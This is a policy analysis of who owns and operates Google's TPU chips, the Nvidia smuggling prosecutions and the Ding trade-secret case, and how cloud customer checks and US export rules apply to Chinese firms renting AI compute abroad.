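Broadcom's disclosures point to a larger purchase. It reported $21 billion in TPU orders from Anthropic, placed in late 2025 and early 2026. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, described a good start toward one gigawatt of TPU computing for Anthropic that year. Epoch AI infers from this that deliveries may have begun in January. It estimates that one gigawatt would power roughly 600,000 Ironwood chips, assuming about 1,700 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server equipment.

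Sources disagree about whether Anthropic is buying this gigawatt or renting it. Tom's Hardware attributes it to an agreement with Google Cloud, which would mean Google owns the chips. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that in June Broadcom closed $35 billion of financing for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as partners. Broadcom would have little reason to arrange financing for machines that Google owned and rented out, so Anthropic is more likely buying the 400,000 to 600,000 chips than renting them.

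Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026, based on forecasts that more than 4 million would be made. Those forecasts now look too high. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that Broadcom shipped about 1.7 million TPUs in the first three quarters. To reach 4 million, it would have to ship 2.3 million in the fourth, nearly three times as many as in the third. If it ships between 800,000 and 1.3 million instead, the total for the year will be 2.5 to 3 million, and Anthropic's purchases will make up about 13 to 24 percent of it. TPUs from Google's other design partner, MediaTek, would lower that share a little.

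In April 2026 Broadcom reported in a filing that Anthropic had committed to a bigger deal, for 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Heise online converts this into 3.5 million Ironwood chips, at about 1,000 watts each. With Epoch AI's allowance for the power used by the rest of the server, the number is closer to 2 million. It could be lower still, because Anthropic will probably receive newer chips that draw more power. Even so, 2 million is more than Broadcom shipped to all customers in the first three quarters of 2026.

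Google began delivering TPU systems to customers in the second quarter of 2026. It expects to record most of the revenue in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. This timing suggests that the first deliveries were small. Google includes these sales in Google Cloud's $514 billion backlog of signed contracts, but most of that backlog is cloud agreements, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips Google will deliver to customers.

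TPUs therefore reach outside owners in two ways. Google sells complete systems and records the revenue, while Broadcom sells racks to Anthropic and reports those orders separately. Counting the TPUs that Google does not own requires both companies' figures. Broadcom may have supplied the first TPUs to go to an outside owner, if it began supplying Anthropic in January, before Google's first deliveries in the spring.

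Arrangements for using TPUs can change quickly, as Meta's did. Tom's Hardware initially described Meta's deal with Google as a rental that might involve 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if early tests went well. By October 2026, Meta was running TPUs in its own data centers. By then, OpenAI was also planning to buy some, and Oracle had announced its rental service.

Anthropic's filing for its share offering discloses roughly $400 billion of commitments linked to TPUs. This figure shows how much Anthropic expects to depend on Google's chips, but not who will have custody of them. Anthropic could spend the same amount renting chips in Google's data centers or buying chips for a site that Fluidstack runs.

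### Sorting the deals by custody

The four custody arrangements now look like this, with current deals separated from those that are planned or whose terms are unclear.

| Arrangement | Current examples | Planned or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google-operated | Google's own research and products; Anthropic's rented TPUs; Google Cloud's other rental customers | The rented part of Meta's deal; any rented part of Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts |
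| Partner-operated | Anthropic's 400,000 to 600,000 purchased TPUs, with Fluidstack as host | Any purchased part of Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts; OpenAI's TPUs, if a hosting company runs them |
| Customer-owned | TPUs in Meta's data centers; systems that Google has delivered to other selected customers | OpenAI's TPUs, if it runs them itself |
| Rented out by another cloud company | None confirmed | Oracle's service from 2027; other cloud companies that Google is trying to win over |

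The Blackstone venture could belong in more than one row, because shared ownership does not determine who operates the machines. The row for Anthropic's purchased chips is also a simplification. Epoch AI links them to a data center that Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and calls the ownership structure complicated. If an official wanted those chips switched off, Anthropic could stop its own work on them, Fluidstack could cut the power, and any lenders might have a say in what happened to the equipment afterward.

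Most of the nearly 100 TPU customers that Google counted in November 2026 probably belong in the first row. A trading firm or university that needs a few hundred chips can rent them without building a data center that suits TPUs. But trading firms also have reasons to want chips on their own premises, because they guard their strategies closely and some need very fast connections to an exchange. Google's count includes both companies that hold chips and companies that only use them remotely, so it can rise without any change in who holds the chips.

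Apple sends requests from its Siri assistant to Gemini models that run on Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Google holds the chips and Apple is its customer, but the requests come from people whom Apple knows and Google may not. So even in the simplest custody arrangement, Google can know its customer without knowing the users. This is less worrying than renting out bare machines, because a Siri user can't run arbitrary code on a TPU.

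### TPUs outside the United States

The clearest cases of TPUs abroad are in Google's own data centers. Google Cloud has for years rented out TPUs located in the Netherlands and Taiwan, as well as in the United States. Google operates these chips, so they remain under its control even when they are abroad. A host government could still order Google to hand over the equipment or keep it running. US officials can give orders to Google, but they can't inspect a data center in another country without that country's consent.

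The number of TPUs outside the United States is harder to estimate. The finding that 72 percent of AI computing power is in the United States covers all AI chips, most of which are Nvidia's. TPUs could be more concentrated there, since Google is an American company with large sites at home, or less concentrated, since it serves users worldwide. Google could resolve this by publishing the number of TPUs in each country.

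The new custodians, Meta and Oracle, are American companies, but both run data centers in other countries and could install TPUs there. Epoch AI notes that Oracle already rents AI chips in data centers outside China to Chinese customers, including ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed such rentals. Once Oracle offers TPUs, a Chinese company might use them without any chip entering China and without becoming a Google customer.

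Nvidia's chips are much more widely spread than TPUs. Sales for what it calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to strengthen another country's AI capacity, made up 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. It says customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom accounted for most of these sales. Local companies own many of the resulting data centers. TPUs had no comparable group of foreign owners at the end of 2025 because Google was not yet selling them.

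### Contract terms that would keep chips in place

Google could keep some control over TPUs after selling them. The sales contract could forbid the buyer to resell the chips without Google's consent, or give Google the right to buy them back. It could also name the building where the chips must stay and require the buyer to notify Google before moving them. If the buyer broke these terms, the contract could let Google withhold software updates and repairs.

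The public descriptions of the TPU deals mostly cover chips, gigawatts and dollars, and give outsiders no basis for assuming that any of these protections exist. In Anthropic's purchase, the seller is Broadcom, so a promise Anthropic made to Broadcom would help Google only if the contract let Google enforce it, or if Google had a separate agreement with Anthropic.

Resale is unlikely to be a problem while TPUs are scarce. Anthropic is short of computing power and has little reason to sell any. But accelerators last for several years, and a company that replaces its Ironwoods around 2030 will have hundreds of thousands of used chips to dispose of. They will be far behind the best chips by then, but still useful to a buyer who cannot get better ones.

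Debt could cause chips to be sold sooner, because a lender whose borrower defaults will usually want to sell any chips pledged as collateral to the highest bidder. Whether lenders could do this with Anthropic's TPUs depends on the terms of the $35 billion financing. A government that cares about who holds the chips would want those terms to require a check on any new buyer.

### Are the chips still in known hands?

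TPUs stayed in Google's hands through 2025, and by a rough calculation most still do. Google had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs at the end of 2025, and Broadcom shipped about 3 million more in the second and third quarters of 2026. If Anthropic had already received all 600,000 Ironwoods it purchased (1.4 million H100-equivalents), it would own about a fifth of the total, or less once the first quarter's shipments are counted. Meta's TPUs and Google's other early deliveries would add to the share owned by others, but Google probably still owns around four fifths of all TPU capacity.

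Google's share could fall quickly. If Anthropic buys most of its 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs rather than renting them, and OpenAI and Meta also take large numbers, other companies could receive a large part of the TPUs made in 2027. How much each company will buy or rent is not publicly known, so any forecast of Google's share would be little more than a guess.

The wider claim, that TPUs stay with Google or its partners, is weaker but more likely to remain true. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle are large American companies that officials can easily find and penalize. They would risk far more by breaking export rules than they could earn from selling a few thousand chips to a smuggler. Nvidia's chips are spread among more owners. Epoch AI's estimates leave roughly a quarter of them outside Nvidia's largest known customers, divided among dozens of neoclouds and other owners that nobody has fully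 listed. Most smuggled chips appear to have passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, and few TPUs are known to have gone to such companies so far.

This advantage comes from Google's choice of customers, which Google can change. Its interest in neoclouds is the most important development to watch, because a neocloud has less to lose than Meta or Oracle and may have to accept customers that those larger companies would turn away.

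## Enforcement cases: smuggled chips and stolen designs

If questionable organizations hold few TPUs, few should end up in China. Court cases and investigations show how Nvidia's chips got there despite US export controls, and therefore which methods a TPU smuggler would have to copy. They also cover the theft of Google's chip designs, which Google's possession of the chips did not prevent.

### The Supermicro case

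In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that the servers went first to a company that posed as the real customer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts this company's orders at $2.5 billion, for about 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors say the company could neither store nor use that many servers, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them to China. They give a value for the diverted servers only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth allegedly reached China.

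According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the conspirators allegedly passed inspections by US officials using dummy servers, replicas of machines that had already left for China. Inspectors therefore have to open some servers or switch them on, not just count them. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the charges became public.

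On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They allege that he financed purchases, arranged shipping and used his own companies to hide the real customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. Shao, Liaw and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, each face three conspiracy charges. Liaw is awaiting trial and the other two are at large, so no court has tested the allegations.

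### Megaspeed

One of Shao's alleged customers was Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia counted the GPUs at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in transit. In Epoch AI's model, it is possible that Megaspeed diverted none.

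Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The December indictment, which does not name Megaspeed as a defendant, appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

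Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. He told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia struggles to control diversion because the leak is probably at its "customer's customer's customer". That explanation fits the Supermicro case better than the Megaspeed case, since press reports name Nvidia itself as one of Megaspeed's suppliers. The indictment accuses neither Huang nor Nvidia of taking part in the scheme.

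The case matters for TPUs because Google now also sells directly to customers. Nvidia dealt with Megaspeed, visited its sites and counted its machines, but still could not account for more than a third of the chips.

### How the routes change

Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged smuggling through companies that looked legitimate, with stopovers in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

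According to Taiwanese prosecutors, smugglers tried to send 64 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to China through Japan, and the authorities intercepted 56 because of problems with the paperwork (Morales, 2026, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*). The other eight got through. In all, 74 servers reached China, so most apparently took another route.

Some purchases are far smaller. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Little-known companies supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia.

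The United States now requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers have responded by looking for suppliers in Europe. Past routes are therefore a poor guide to where a diverted TPU would travel, though smugglers would probably use similar methods, such as front companies, brokers and false labels.

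### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 211,000 to just under 1.1 million. That is equivalent to 660,000 H100s in computing power, or roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, both with wide ranges. The first starts from publicly alleged diversions, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. It comes to about 700,000.

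The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. A known 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 percent had come to light, and 3 million if only 10 percent had. Neither total is adjusted for false allegations or failed shipments. We cannot tell from the cases which total is closer, because they cover only smugglers who were caught, and more careful smugglers may operate differently.

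Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the known total of 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026, before prosecutors linked them, so it may have counted some chips twice. One of the better-established cases, in which a plea deal indicates that the chips reached China, involved only 1,776 H100s.

Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled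 to China via Malaysia*). Smuggling would explain the gap, because China does not ban the sale of these chips, so importers have less reason to hide them there than in Malaysia.

### No known case of a smuggled TPU

There is no known English-language court record or news report of a TPU being smuggled into China or found there. Every chip model named in Epoch AI's table of cases is made by Nvidia. The chips that sellers openly advertised on Chinese social media in 2025 were also Nvidia's, according to the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

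This evidence is weaker than it seems. C4ADS searched for Nvidia chips, so it could not have found TPUs. Customs records of servers do not show whose chips are inside. English-language reporting could easily have missed a few TPUs offered on a Chinese-language trading site.

Timing matters more, because until 2026 a smuggler would have had to steal a TPU from Google or its manufacturers. In the Supermicro case, the first charges came about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. At that pace, charges over any TPUs diverted from Google's first deliveries to customers, in spring 2026, would not become public until early 2027.

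### Why a diverted TPU would be harder to use

An Nvidia server is nearly ideal for smuggling. It typically holds eight GPUs, works by itself and connects to other machines through standard network equipment. A reseller can sell one server to a university or a hundred to a cloud company, and the buyer can run the same software as any other customer.

A smuggler with TPUs would face difficulties at each stage.

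1. **Dividing the goods.** A reseller who wanted to supply small buyers would have to take a 64-chip rack apart and provide power and cooling for the pieces.
2. **Connecting the chips.** To join several racks into a pod over Google's proprietary links, the buyer would need the optical switches and the software that sets them up. Without these, the buyer would have isolated racks, which are of little use for training the largest models.
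3. **Running a program.** A customer with TPUs on its premises presumably has working copies of Google's compiler and runtime software, and a thief could take those too. But the buyer would then be stuck with that version, unable to get fixes from Google or adapt it easily without the source code.
4. **Keeping the chips working.** Large clusters constantly lose parts. Google and its partners are the obvious source of spare boards, and they would have no reason to supply a smuggler's customer.
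5. **Finding engineers.** Far more people have worked with Nvidia's software than with TPUs, and many of those who know TPUs best work for Google.
6. **Selling the chips on.** Hundreds of traders deal in banned Nvidia chips in China. There is no comparable market for TPUs, so a buyer could not easily check the price or resell them later.

These difficulties lower what a buyer will pay for smuggled TPUs. Epoch AI puts the price of smuggled Nvidia servers in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If TPUs started from the same markup, a discount of a third to a half for the extra trouble would eliminate the smuggler's profit, even before shipping and bribes. Smugglers would then make more money from Nvidia servers, as long as they could still get them.

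### Would these obstacles last?

The lack of official support is probably the weakest of the obstacles. Nvidia does not service diverted systems either, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) called diversion "a losing proposition" for that reason. Buyers in China have acquired hundreds of thousands of the chips anyway. But they can learn from a large community of other Nvidia users, which a TPU buyer could not do to the same extent.

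Most of the other obstacles are fixed costs, so they matter less to a large buyer. Suppose it costs $50 million to adapt a developer's software to TPUs and build the missing tools. That is $50,000 per chip for a buyer of 1,000 chips, twice the roughly $25,000 that Anthropic is paying for each TPU in a finished rack, but only $500 per chip for a buyer of 100,000. The obstacles should therefore deter the universities and small traders in the C4ADS study much more than a leading Chinese AI company or a government program. Such a company or program might also want complete racks, in which case it would not need to divide them.

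Some Chinese engineers also know how to build large AI systems without Nvidia chips, since Huawei runs an AI data center in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Every improvement in PyTorch support for TPUs would help people using smuggled TPUs as well as legitimate customers.

Direct sales also create more opportunities for smuggling. More people outside Google now handle TPUs, including installers and hosting company staff, and used racks will eventually come up for sale. Dealing only with a short list of reputable companies does not rule out a dishonest insider. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a cofounder of the manufacturer.

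Still, smugglers would find it hard to use current TPU customers as cover. A front company can pose as a new cloud business in Malaysia, but not as Meta, and Anthropic would have good reason to look for a missing rack. Selling TPUs to neoclouds would give front companies more businesses to imitate. Chinese developers also have less reason to buy smuggled chips because they can rent chips legally abroad.

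The absence of TPU cases could be because TPUs are hard to use or because nobody has yet had much chance to steal them. The second explanation is enough to account for the record through 2025. The first can't be properly tested until many customers have had TPUs for a few years.

### The theft of Google's designs

Google lost information about how its chips work even though it kept the chips in its own buildings. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. According to US prosecutors, the files covered the design of TPU chips and systems, Google's GPU systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

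While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another in Shanghai. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

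In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. As evidence, prosecutors pointed to his application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he promised to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of such intent or knowledge, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions, which carry up to ten years in prison per count. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

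Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, on the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and on three related investment entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

Stolen designs would not give China a supply of TPUs, because making the chips also requires advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory, and US controls restrict China's access to both. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected output of AI computing power in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and better designs would do little to relieve that shortage. The system software may be more valuable, because knowing how to coordinate thousands of chips and keep them running through failures could help a Chinese company get more out of the chips it already has.

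Files like these could also make smuggled TPUs more useful, because they might explain links and software that a buyer would otherwise have to work out. Ding's trial produced no evidence of a plan to use his files this way, and they predate Ironwood, the generation that Google's customers are now installing. But stolen TPUs are unattractive partly because Google keeps such technical details secret, and an employee can take files far more easily than a rack of chips.

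## Customer checks: what cloud providers know and whom they serve

A Chinese AI company that can rent advanced chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, so cloud providers usually decided whether to serve these companies. The second claimed advantage of TPUs is that their users are easier to verify, and a provider such as Google does know a great deal about its customers. But in several recent cases, a provider knew its customer was Chinese and served it anyway.

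### The cloud provider as intermediary

Governments require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could do the same for AI. Few providers have enough chips to train a leading model, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could monitor much of the industry through a handful of firms. A provider could protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

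Providers already collect much of the information this would take, mainly for billing and maintenance.

| Type of information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, bank details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, if they accept slower work |
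| Chip activity | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, if they accept slower work |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider's records are therefore most reliable on how much computing a customer used and least reliable on who the customer is. This makes export controls harder to apply, because they often depend on the customer's identity. A front company can have a real name, real directors and a real bank account, so the provider has to look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. Such checks are expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to need them.

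A cloud provider can also use billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done on its chips. A full Ironwood pod can perform at most about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per second. A 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, the pod would take 54 days to perform that many, or 27 days with 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. A customer who rented one pod for three weeks therefore can't have crossed the threshold on it, whatever program it ran. The calculation leaves out anything the customer ran outside that provider's cloud.

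It is harder for providers to tell what kind of job a customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites an experiment in which a program used records of chip activity to identify which of ten model designs a job involved, with 95 percent accuracy. Even that may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training runs that the customer must report, and the program misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It will flag 9 or 10 of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Real customers' jobs also vary more than the test jobs did, and some customers will disguise theirs. The paper therefore recommends that providers ask large customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with the records, and investigate mismatches.

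Providers don't normally see a customer's code and data, because they design their services to keep these private. They can probably tell that someone is training a large model, but not what the model is for. Confidential computing would hide still more, though it might also let customers prove selected facts about a job. A government could force providers to inspect customers' code and data, but Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that compelled access to encrypted data raises constitutional concerns in the United States, under the protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Providers' limited view matters more for AI safety rules than for export controls, because a provider can know that a customer such as Tencent is Chinese without reading its code.

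A provider that finds a problem can refuse the customer, withhold chips until the customer proves it has notified the government, reduce the number of chips, end the service or report the customer to the authorities. Closing an account is routine, but providers cannot yet block one model and leave the rest of the account open without inspecting the customer's code or data.

Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a sale leaves no direct control of this kind. But when a provider ends a rental, the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied out, so the cutoff has to come early to do much good.

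### The rule proposed in 2024

US export controls at first covered chips but not their remote use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warned that this gap could give foreign militaries access to chips they could not buy, and proposed customer checks modeled on those in banking.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), for American companies that rent out raw computing capacity, known as infrastructure as a service. Each company would need a written program for collecting and verifying its foreign customers' identities, and would have to report to Commerce on how it runs that program. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), providers would also have to make sure their foreign resellers comply.

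Providers would also have to tell Commerce when they have "knowledge" of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

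BIS took comments until April 29, 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalized, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025, which weakened the case for the reports on training. The revocation did not affect the other, a 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which supports the identity checks.

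Even if it had taken effect, the rule would mostly have required providers to know their customers and pass on information. A Chinese company that gave its real name and owners would have passed the identity check. The provider would have had to turn it away only if the Secretary of Commerce had used a separate power to prohibit dealings with a particular foreign person or country.

Better reporting would still have helped the government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS was compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. Cloud providers already knew the locations of the chips they rented to Chinese customers.

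### Google's Chinese customers

In 2024 The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering to rent Nvidia chips in data centers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI startups. Many smaller cloud companies did the same, and the export rules did not cover such rentals. Google was therefore willing to serve such customers two years before it began delivering TPUs to other companies' data centers.

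The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (July 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation in which Google and OpenAI confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms accused of ties to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal because the list did not prohibit them and the subsidiaries are formally Singaporean companies.

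Google replied that it offers its AI tools in markets that include Singapore and Hong Kong, and that its usage policies forbid distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026) also reports that Google pointed to its safeguards. Google conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user. OpenAI argued that nationality alone should not decide who gets access, and said it serves Chinese-owned companies only where it can enforce its safeguards.

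The companies' strongest defense is that they can monitor these customers and cut them off. OpenAI had done so a month earlier, when it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported them to the US government. If American companies refused all such customers, some would go to providers that monitor less closely. But this defense depends on the provider looking for misuse, and outsiders can't easily check how thoroughly it does so.

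Selling access to a model also differs from renting out chips. A customer of Google's Gemini models sends requests and receives answers. It can't load its own programs onto the chips or use them to train its own model from scratch, although it may try to learn from the answers. A customer that rents chips runs its own code, which the provider doesn't see. If the Singapore subsidiaries used Gemini, their requests probably ran on TPUs, as requests from Apple's Siri do, but they would not be renting TPUs.

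Neither report says that a Chinese-owned company rented TPUs, and it is unclear whether any has. Google counts nearly 100 TPU customers but does not break that figure down by nationality, and a subsidiary's name may reveal nothing about its parent. Google was willing to offer Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, which is a reason not to assume that it would have refused them TPUs.

### Nscale and Oracle

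Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that nearly three quarters of the British neocloud Nscale's 2025 sales came from Spring, a Singapore company that the Financial Times identified as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring's contract was for Nvidia chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway, where a $105 million loan financed 2,304 B200 chips. The arrangement was reportedly legal.

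Investors could not have learned this from Nscale's filings. The prospectus for its share offering does not name its largest customer. The loan agreement, filed separately, names Spring but not ByteDance. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) notes that a supporting document describes Spring only as a significant customer.

Nscale itself would have learned little from a customer check. In April 2025 it was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the strength of a planned partnership with ByteDance, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025), and its pitch to lenders included having a Chinese tenant. Spring later accounted for about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue for the year, so Nscale would have lost most of its revenue by turning Spring away.

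Nscale has since sought more Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports deals worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia, and ByteDance is leasing capacity in Iceland and Norway. The deals are at different stages, and the total may change. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) traces the figure to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times.

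Oracle has also made such a deal, so they are not limited to small companies in need of revenue. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tencent signed a five-year lease in 2026 for about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia. That is roughly 17 times as many chips as in Tencent's Indonesian deal with Nscale. Tencent is paying about 30 percent of the price in advance. Its executives said that the computing power would go first to training larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to running them.

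Oracle's deal matters for TPUs because Oracle plans to offer them on its cloud in 2027. Oracle is unlikely to smuggle chips, but it was willing to provide a very large amount of computing power to a company on the Pentagon's list when the law allowed it.

### Knowing a customer is not refusing one

Better identity checks would have changed little in these cases. Google confirmed its sales to the subsidiaries, Nscale promoted its partnership with ByteDance to lenders, and Oracle signed a multibillion-dollar lease with Tencent. The providers knew enough to refuse, but they had commercial reasons to accept these customers and no general legal duty to turn them away.

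Anthropic bars Chinese companies, and foreign companies they own, from its most advanced models. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude model. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked ordinary. If the accusation is correct, Anthropic could not reliably recognize a customer it had decided to refuse.

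Large chip rentals are easier to police than chatbot accounts because a customer who wants thousands of linked chips has to negotiate a contract and make large payments, so it can't hide among millions of small users. The customer can still hide who owns it, or split its order among several front companies. If those companies all rented from Google, Google could compare their payments, login locations and patterns of use to help detect the split. Its records would help less if each company used a different provider.

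A refusal by Google alone would also have had a limited effect, because Tencent found 100,000 chips at Oracle and was arranging more at Nscale. A rule that covers all the main providers would avoid this problem, which a voluntary location check also has.

Such a rule now exists for some rentals. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, a provider needs to identify its customers' ultimate parent companies. Google has the staff and records to do this well, whether a customer rents TPUs or Nvidia chips.

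### When Google does not run the TPUs

Google's knowledge of users depends on custody. The table assumes that no contract gives Google extra rights to information.

| Arrangement | Who can identify the user? | What does Google see? | Who can end the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-operated | Google | Identity, billing and cluster activity | Google |
| Partner-operated | The chips' owner, and perhaps the host | Mainly requests for software and support | The owner or the host |
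| Customer-owned | The owner | Mainly requests for software and support | The owner |
| Rented out by another cloud company | The other cloud company | Its dealings with that company | The other cloud company |

Fluidstack, which hosts the TPUs Anthropic purchased, can presumably see how much power the racks draw but has no obvious reason to know who is sending requests to Claude. Anthropic has to check those users itself. This may work well, given Anthropic's strict policy, but Google's customer checks don't contribute to it.

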